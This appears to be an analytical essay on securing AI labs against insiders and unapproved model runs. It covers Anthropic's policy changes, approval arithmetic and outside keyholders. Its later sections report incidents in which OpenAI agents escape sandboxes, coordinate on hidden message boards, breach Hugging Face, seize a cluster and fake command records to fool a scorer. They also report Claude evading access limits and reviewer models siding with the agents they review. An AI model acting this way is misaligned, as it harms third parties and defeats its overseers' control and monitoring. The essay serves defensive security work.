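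In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk". A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", without defining the phrase. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic rewrote the footnote to promise robust controls against "basic insider risk" and put both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope. Basic insider risk meant risk from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider was someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

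So "sophisticated" describes a person's access, not their skill. A researcher who may request four hours with the weights counts as sophisticated even if they are less skilled than a hacker in the sales department, who counts as basic. Of the four people in the table, the cluster administrator is clearly out of scope, and the researcher and the security team member very likely are too. The executive is also out of scope if the company's rules let executives request access.

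Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its changelog gives two reasons for it. First, the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A widely shared way around the safeguards would lead to that more easily than theft would, so the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. Second, the threat from models that could automate research generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, not from theft.

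These are fair reasons to worry less about theft by employees, but not about unapproved runs, which a single employee can start without taking any weights out of the company. The second is even a reason to worry more about such runs, since a company that fears sabotage by its own AI systems has more need to control who can start one.

The current policy, version 3.4, contains neither footnote. For future models, Anthropic no longer lists required controls and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which never covered sophisticated insiders.

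Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. They apply once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, a threshold Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met. From then on, a developer should be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation on its own. Its plan for the same threshold, the "eyes on everything" logging, would record an executive's exception but not block it.

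### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees can reach the machines. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued on the forum LessWrong that this probably breached the company's own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for partners. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of the three providers backed an attempt to steal model weights, that company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines holding them, and a competent team could then extract the weights.

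Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised to do, but did not find its choice especially reckless. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and later wrote that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the change put the scenario out of scope. He counts anyone with authorized access as an insider, regardless of employer. Such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. A US definition quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) is also based on authorized access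 and doesn't mention employment.

The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights. Habryka estimated that this would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that outsiders made up most of the group, then explained that the phrase was supposed to mean people authorized to access the weights themselves. He had asked around, but it was still unclear why the footnote said something else.

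If this concession excludes only people with authorized access to the weights, Anthropic has to be well protected against a data-centre manager without that access. Karnofsky's impression was that it is, though he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. The evidence is mixed. Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and recent attacks on confidential computing through physical access to memory support his point.

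Habryka seems right about the wording. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and few readers would count a rival's chief executive among Anthropic's insiders. It is much less certain that anyone at a provider would ever try. Karnofsky offered to argue for clearer wording in the next version, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped the footnote, and version 3.4 uses "insiders" without defining it.

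When a lab rents machines, the provider's staff have roughly the same ability to start unapproved runs as cluster administrators, and they can also physically open the server. The lab's admission rules don't bind them because they work at a level below its control plane. The lab should give them their own row in the table, based on what they can access, and release keys only to machines it has been able to inspect.

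### Three cases

In the best-known prosecution of an AI insider, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to the original 2024 indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres rather than a model.

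A checkpoint registry would not have stopped this, and neither would a limit on outgoing data designed for weights. If each file were two megabytes, 500 files would total one gigabyte, which would take 100 seconds to upload at ten megabytes per second. Narrower access to documents and alerts on uploads to personal accounts are the relevant controls. Prosecutors also said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Any control that requires two people can fail if one does the other a favour without asking questions.

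ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It denied rumours that the sabotage had affected thousands of accelerators and caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unharmed. It later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. Little is public beyond the company's account.

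If that account is right, the intern fits the first row of the table, a person with ordinary access. The relevant control is approval of the training job, which fixes the code the job may run, so a change by someone outside the team needs a second person's approval. Research code changes too often for full review, as Google found with its own checks on programs, but a signed record of which code each run used would at least have shortened the search for the cause.

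The case closest to an unapproved run happened at Anthropic. The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a credential and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

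Admission control and encryption could not have stopped the contractors, who only sent requests to a model that was already running with permission. A credential tied to one person and one task would have stopped them. Monitoring could have caught them by comparing each account's requests with its assigned work. Ninety minutes is a good response time, but the company had noticed nothing for weeks before that. Anthropic could have fully met the ASL-3 security standard throughout, because that standard concerns the theft of weights. Filters against misuse come under a separate ASL-3 standard for deployment.

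Somebody discovered these cases and made them public. Any such list would miss insiders careful enough to avoid detection, so these cases are little help in estimating how often insiders misuse models.

### How much a second approver helps

Multi-party authorization is the main defence against three of the four people in the table, so it matters how often approvers approve a bad request. If each approver does so 20 percent of the time, and a request needs two approvers who decide independently, 4 percent of bad requests pass (0.2 × 0.2).

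Many two-person rules count the requester as one of the two people. Anthropic's rule for access to weights requires authorization from a second party, so a request needs only one approver. The figure against a dishonest requester is then 20 percent.

A busy approver may also sign because a respected colleague already has. If an approver deciding independently signs 20% of bad requests, and the second approver copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise decides independently, the share of bad requests that pass is 0.2 × (*c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*)).

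| How often the second approver copies the first | Bad requests that pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| A quarter of the time | 8% |
| Half the time | 12% |
| Nine times in ten | 18% |
| Always | 20% |

Adding approvers is a poor remedy for copying. If there are three approvers, and the second and third each copy the first one's decision half the time, 7 percent of bad requests pass, which is more than with two approvers who never copy. It takes less effort to choose two approvers from different teams and hide each one's decision from the other until both have answered.

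Letting requesters choose their approvers does even more damage. Suppose that eight of a lab's ten approvers each approve 10 percent of bad requests and the other two each approve 60 percent, so the average is still 20 percent. If software assigns two approvers at random, 3.6 percent of bad requests pass. If an insider knows which two are careless and chooses them, 36 percent pass.

Random assignment also limits collusion but can't eliminate it. Suppose one of ten approvers is working with the requester and each of the others approves 20 percent of improper requests. A requester who can choose both approvers has a 20 percent chance of success, compared with about 7 percent if they are drawn at random. If both approvers are colluding with the requester, the two-approver rule does nothing, and the lab has to rely on its records.

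An insider can also succeed by repeatedly submitting new bad requests. If each has a 4 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 25 gets through is 64 percent. Each refusal should therefore be logged with its reasons, and after a second refusal, someone new should ask what is going on.

A lab can measure all this by planting bad requests. Out of 100, about four should pass if the approvers work independently and about 20 if they copy each other, a difference large enough to detect. Approvers may resent the tests, but without them the lab won't know which row of the table applies to it.

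### Dividing powers and keeping the record

Approvals protect a lab only if nobody can act without them. Separation of duties means no single person holds enough rights to complete a harmful action. To run an unapproved checkpoint, somebody needs the encrypted files, a key and a machine to run it on. To hide the run, they also need a way to keep it out of the log. If a lab gives these powers to different people, nobody can complete a hidden run without colluding with others.

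The division between requesters and approvers is often weaker in practice than on paper. Someone covering for a colleague on holiday may hold both sets of rights, and keep them afterwards because nobody remembers to revoke them. A person who can reset other people's logins can in effect be both requester and approver. The lab should therefore list what each person could do by using every right they have, including the right to grant themselves more. Small labs will find it hard to keep the rights separate, because if only three people understand the key service, each of them will probably end up able to do nearly everything.

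The log matters most for insiders whom no other control stops. How much it protects depends on how often it sends its latest digest to a separate system, because an administrator can rewrite the latest entries unnoticed until the next digest goes out. Sending a digest every minute instead of once a day shortens that window from up to a day to up to a minute, and it adds almost no network traffic because each digest is only 32 bytes.

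Digests can't reveal an event that was never logged. If an administrator stops the control plane from recording a job, the log will be incomplete but still consistent. The key service and the power meters should therefore keep separate records, managed by different people, so that anyone hiding a run would have to falsify all of them to match.

### Exceptions ordered by leadership

An executive who wants an untested model for a demonstration next week is unlikely to see asking for an exception as an attack on the company. They will ask the head of infrastructure, who will ask the approvers. The head of infrastructure and the approvers all report to the executive, directly or indirectly.

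Suppose an approver normally approves 20 percent of bad requests, but 80 percent under the pressure. Two approvers who must both agree would then let 64 percent through, and five would let 33 percent through. Adding to the first two a third approver who doesn't feel the pressure, and so still approves 20 percent, would cut the share from 64 to 13 percent. Adding one approver whom the executive can't dismiss therefore helps more than adding several whom the executive can.

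Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and the deployment plans that follow from it. Anthropic then sends the decision, the report and the internal feedback to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

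Other provisions make a bad decision harder to hide. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer also goes to a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

These rules are useful, but they cover violations of the policy, and the policy does not commit the lab to running only approved checkpoints. An employee who saw the chief executive order an unapproved run might have nothing to report under the policy. A lab that wants to bind its leaders first has to put that commitment in writing.

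The rule could let the executive request an exception but never approve one. The request would go into the approval record under the executive's name, and any exception would cover one checkpoint and expire within days, like emergency access. Software would notify a named board member before the job started. An approver could refuse without justifying it to the executive, and nobody could replace that approver for the same request. Recording the executive's name would probably stop most improper exceptions, since people are less willing to give an order when it has their name on it.

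### A keyholder outside the company

None of this stops a chief executive who has the board's support or is willing to ignore the board. Stopping one would require someone outside the company to hold a key. The lab would set up its key service to accept certain changes only with the outsider's signature as well as the usual internal ones. The outsider could not review the 10,000 jobs a day that need ordinary approval, but could review changes to the key policy and exceptions ordered by leadership, which might come to a few a week.

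Of the arrangements described here, only this one stops the executive in the last row of the table. It also helps if the whole security team is compromised or under pressure, because the signer's salary and career don't depend on the company's managers.

Spies might target the outsider, but they would still need people inside the lab, because the outsider would hold no weights and the signature alone would not give access to them. Requiring an outside signature can also cause delays, so stopping a model should never need one. If a single keyholder is reachable within an hour 95 percent of the time, one request in 20 has to wait longer. If any two of three keyholders can sign, and their absences are unrelated, fewer than one in 100 does.

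It is harder to say who the outsider should be. An auditor who depends on the lab for income may sign whatever the lab asks. A government agency would be more independent, but it would gain power over a private company's most valuable asset, and it might want exceptions of its own. Anthropic's trust is a candidate, since it already approves the choice of outside reviewers and can demand a review, although the policy gives it no keys. Any outsider will know less than the lab's staff about whether a request is sensible, but could still check whether the right people had signed and whether the board knew.

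The most serious objection is that the company owns the machines, so its leaders could order staff to build a second key service or to copy weights from a job that had already decrypted them. An outside keyholder can't prevent this. But the order would have to go to more people and would be much harder to pass off as routine, so somebody would be more likely to refuse or report it.

A lab that isn't ready to give an outsider a veto can start by sending the outsider digests of its log and a monthly count of exceptions. The outsider couldn't block anything, but could prove that the log had changed if the company's leaders later deleted an exception from it.

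## Testing the controls against AI agents working in the lab

An agent working for a researcher usually has some of that researcher's access, so a control that stops the researcher should also stop the agent. But several controls depend on facts about people that aren't true of agents, such as having one account each, going home at night and wanting to keep their jobs. In a threat model from April 2026, Anthropic described how a model with powerful access inside an organisation could exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decision-making. Three months later, OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

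### How agents differ from insiders

Agents far outnumber staff. OpenAI's internal coding agents run perhaps 200,000 sessions a day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a single set of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has an 86 percent chance of appearing at least once among 20,000 agents.

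Agents also do a growing share of the research, including research into other agents. The three investigators left most of the reading to agents, which went through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used roughly $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the security of its research environments. Once agents write and review a lab's infrastructure code, one of them will eventually edit the program that decides whether its own next job may run.

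People often give many agents the same credential, because setting up thousands of separate ones is tedious. The logs then show all the agents' activity under one account, and nobody can cut off one agent without cutting off all of them.

Agents also work on weekends. Most of the July attack on Hugging Face took place on a Saturday and Sunday, and agents took over OpenAI's cluster the following Sunday.

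The fear of being caught restrains most employees but seems to have had little effect on these agents. METR found that some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Some even tried to recruit agents that had little of their budget left and so had little to lose. A log with names in it may deter an executive from ordering an unapproved run, but with agents like these it mainly helps the people who investigate afterwards.

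### The warnings from May to early July

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents work in sandboxes without direct access to the internet. However, they could download software packages from a service that OpenAI ran inside its research environment, and they escaped through it each time.

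| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the package service | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and the internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | No response reported |
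| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
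| 10–13 July | Obtained Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | No response reported |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and responders stopped the evaluations |

The incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. More agents found the notes and started answering. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all a shared credential for the service.

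OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board. The leaders of the July response did not, so they treated the takeover as a fault in one piece of software. Agents had a new message board within three days of the rebuilt service coming online.

The July takeover also came to light only because the agents overloaded the service and broke it, after holding administrator rights for eight days. Agents that put less load on the service might have kept those rights for longer.

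### The breach of Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes roughly 95 percent of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the other 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. Both models ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

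The impossible tasks explain much of what happened. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model has ever solved make up 22 percent of the set of 898, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had got them honestly. They went into Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

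On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from access to a single program to administrator-level access across several clusters. By the end, they had run code on 41 of the programs that serve datasets to Hugging Face's users, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

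When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 percent of them took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

OpenAI was slow to realize that it was connected to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials only on 20 July, among the files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company.

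### The takeover of a research cluster on 19 July

By then OpenAI was dealing with a second problem, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face attack. On 19 July, agents in one evaluation escaped from their container to the machine underneath. In another evaluation, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found key material that another model's agents had left in a place anyone could read during an earlier attack. The later agents used it to regain administrator rights over the package service, and then became administrators of the cluster.

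According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual identity-related activity by accounts connected with the package service. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the service that stores the company's passwords and keys. At 15:59 they had full control of a machine in the cluster, and by about 16:35 they were using their rights to start privileged programs on it. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since set monitoring targets that allow an hour from detection to a pause. If responders had met those targets, the evaluations would have stopped 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

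Agents had also replaced a trusted container image in the package service's cache with one of their own, in an attack that began on 9 July. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the substitute. Matching images by digest would have exposed the replacement.

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators from METR and Redwood Research report that the agents reached any model weights or started a model on the cluster. The investigators couldn't have settled the question, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the events of 19 July and the extent of the security breach. The absence of such a report doesn't show that the agents couldn't have done these things. According to an OpenAI conference talk quoted by METR, the cluster ran the package service, so there may have been no weights that the agents could easily reach. OpenAI then withdrew the research model's whole family and extended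 its monitoring.

The public evidence is also limited because OpenAI's report and the outside one both depend on records that OpenAI selected or collected. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report.

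### What each control would have done

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the evaluations were approved runs. The company had chosen the models and the tasks and had switched the safeguards off on purpose, so a checkpoint registry would have let the jobs start. The incident shows how the other controls would fare against an agent that is already running inside the lab and starts looking for more access. Suppose that on 19 July the agents had tried to start a model of their own.

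| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Admission control | Would refuse the job until the agents became cluster administrators, and could not be relied on afterwards |
| Credentials for storage | Would fail if the agents could issue valid ones themselves |
| Encrypted weights | Would hold if the key service were separate from everything the agents had reached |
| Accounts of accelerator use | Would show a model running without a job, if the agents couldn't alter the readings |
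| Limit on outgoing data | Would slow the theft of weights, but not the theft of passwords |

Admission control fails first, because an administrator can delete the rule. Storing rules in files on the control plane's own machines would prevent this, but those rules don't apply to programs started directly on a machine, and the agents had full control of one machine.

Keys held elsewhere might still have protected the weights, but only if the credentials for reaching those keys were also held elsewhere. The 956 secrets included the master keys of the package service and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm that morning. If the token for a key service had been in the same store, the agents would have had that too. The key service therefore needs its own accounts and administrators, as well as attestation.

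A limit on outgoing data would not have protected the secrets. If each were four kilobytes, all 956 would total less than four megabytes, which would take under half a second to send at ten megabytes per second.

OpenAI similarly concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls because no single control is fully robust. Independence is hard to achieve because controls that look separate often share a login system or a password store, and an agent that breaks into the shared system gets past all of them. A lab can check for this by listing every account that could switch off each control. It should then split any account that appears on more than one list.

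### Claude's unintended actions at Anthropic

Agents from developers other than OpenAI have misbehaved too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Four of the more serious incidents involved Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth,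 from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 working years, so a lab of this size has no real alternative to using AI.

In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and judged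 that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of the four kinds involves model weights, but in two of them Claude met a restriction and looked for a way round it, which is directly relevant to a lab that wants to refuse unapproved checkpoints. When admission control refuses a checkpoint, a researcher will probably request approval or complain, whereas an agent may try a second cluster, another account or a copy of the file, all within a minute. A lab should therefore watch what an agent does after a refusal more closely than the refusal itself, and end the task if the agent starts looking for a way round it. Anthropic has built a similar control, a new classifier that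 it says detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### How reliable the monitors are

In most monitoring of agents, one model reads what another has done and, where possible, its reasoning. There are signs that this is becoming less dependable. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported, when OpenAI published the system card for its Astra model, that Astra is very good at avoiding monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, concluded in December that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

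The July incident also raises the problem that agents can falsify the record that a monitor reads. METR found that in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the logs accurately recorded false reports from the agents' tools, but a monitor would still be misled. The lab should record an agent's actions from outside the machine the agent works on.

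The other problem is that the reviewing model can adopt the point of view of the agent it is reviewing. The investigators often saw this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The first reviewer's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewer judged that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, meaning from the other agents in the attack.

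METR found no case of the model reviewers lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators still thought the help was worth having, because they could not have read the material themselves in the time available. For a lab too, model reviewers are good for finding things that people should look at, but much less suitable for deciding that nothing is wrong.

### Giving every agent its own identity

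A lab can keep agents within bounds much more easily if it knows which agent did what. When a task starts, the lab should automatically issue each agent an identity that is valid only for that task.

| Entry | Illustrative content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A number that no other agent has | The lab can stop this agent alone |
| Model | The digest of its checkpoint | Withdrawing the checkpoint cancels every agent that runs on it |
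| Responsible person | The researcher who started the task | Somebody has to answer the alerts |
| Started by | Another agent, if one delegated the work | Investigators can follow the chain |
| Rights | One code repository, and jobs of up to 16 accelerators | The agent gets less access than the researcher has |
| Expiry | The end of the task, or 12 hours | A copied credential soon stops working |

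Including the model's digest in each agent's identity is worthwhile even in a lab that adopts few other controls. OpenAI took nine days to find the last running checkpoint it reported from the research model's family. If every identity had included the digest, OpenAI could have searched for the agents involved by model. A lab running 200,000 sessions a day would issue a little over two identities a second, a modest load for an automated service.

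Each agent should have its own credential. If 1,200 agents send 70,000 messages through one account, the log shows an account that is busy around the clock, as any popular service's account would be. With separate credentials, the log would show that 1,200 agents supposed to be downloading software were each sending dozens of messages instead.

But separate identities would not have prevented the message board. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, and a new board appeared on 8 July because every agent could still see traces of what the others had done in the same service. Agents that have no reason to cooperate should each get their own copy of a service or use one that hides other users' activity. OpenAI says it now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can reach.

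### Keeping approvals and rules in human hands

An agent should never approve another agent's request for weights, for wider rights or for an exception. Two approvers protect a lab when their mistakes are unrelated, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and may also be inclined to help each other. If agents approved bad requests as often as the agents on the board joined the attack, which was 90 percent of the time, three approvers in a row would still let 73 percent of bad requests through. That comparison is pessimistic, because the agents on the board had been stuck on impossible tasks for hours and reviewers usually haven't. Still, the episode with the malicious change suggests that an agent can mistake other agents' consent for permission. Agents can safely check requests for missing entries and refuse them, but approval should require a person.

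People also have to approve every change to the admission rules, the key service's policy, the list of approved signers and the monitors' settings. This only works if the code that enforces these rules is small. Suppose agents propose 5,000 code changes a day across the lab and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing all of them would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time staff. If only ten of those changes affect enforcement, having two people review each one would take ten hours a day in total. The lab should therefore keep enforcement code in a separate repository, where agents can suggest changes but not merge them.

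A reviewer, especially a tired one, can miss a subtle hole in code that an agent wrote. After each change, the lab should automatically submit a job with an unregistered checkpoint and confirm that every cluster still refuses it, because this test doesn't depend on anyone understanding the code.

The remaining rule is to put enforcement where agents can't reach it. The key service, the tamper-evident log, the power readings and the tool that stops jobs should run on machines that no agent can log in to, under accounts that no research system can create. Agents that help maintain these systems should work on a copy. A lab that uses its models to look for weaknesses, as OpenAI does, still has to let them attack something realistic. It can give them a replica with false keys, but they will miss some faults that exist only in the original.

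### What this costs automated research

One objection to making agents wait for people is that people are slow. A lab uses agents partly because they can work without waiting for anyone, and it loses some of that advantage under this rule.

The approvers' workload depends on how often agents need approval. If one in 1,000 of 200,000 daily sessions needs it, ten approvers get 20 requests each, which take a little over three hours at ten minutes per request. If one in 100 does, each approver has 33 hours of work a day and will start approving requests without reading them. Agents submit requests at all hours, so if a single team works nine to five on weekdays, 76 percent of requests arrive when nobody is there. The average wait, including for requests made during working hours, is then about 15 hours, for a task that may take an agent 20 minutes. Having approvers in three time zones nearly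 eliminates the wait on weekdays.

Standing approvals remove most of the remaining burden. Agents rarely need a new checkpoint with new rights for ordinary work, and a team can approve a class of jobs once and let thousands of agents use it. The restrictions most hinder research in which agents train and test new models in a loop, because every round produces a checkpoint nobody has reviewed. The lab can approve the loop as a single training job with a fixed environment, but agents then can't move a promising model out of that environment when nobody is available to approve it. This may put the lab at a real disadvantage against a competitor whose agents can.

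Labs also have to account for the work they lose when weak controls force a pause. After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). AISI stopped its highest-risk evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No published figures allow a proper comparison, but a few such pauses could easily outweigh whatever a lab saved by letting its agents skip approvals.

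### Whether better alignment matters more

Some people think this effort is misplaced. They argue that if agents keep finding flaws nobody knew about, any security control will eventually fail, and the lasting solution is to train agents that don't attack the controls. Researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic blames its own incidents partly on operational security and partly on two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

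After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure that isn't part of its task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, without adding any new barriers. OpenAI had also found that training had made the problem worse, because some tasks rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. The research model did this more often as one of its training runs went on. Fixing those tasks would remove one cause of the problem.

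The hundredfold drop is a preliminary result, though, and even that reduction would have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Seven agents could hardly have organised the same campaign, but it took only one to find the exposed credentials. A lab also can't rely on good behaviour when it tests a model's full capabilities, because it deliberately removes the product's safeguards for those tests.

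A lab can quickly test whether a cluster refuses an unregistered checkpoint, but it is harder to tell whether alignment has worked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

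For an approved agent with broad rights, alignment probably does matter more than the controls, which let it do a great deal and can't anticipate every misuse. But a lab can't count on the alignment of unapproved checkpoints, which include untested snapshots, variants with the refusals removed and models withdrawn for misbehaving, so it has to keep them from running. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the July investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is even possibly right, labs should build the containment now, because they know how to, and continue alignment research while it is in place.
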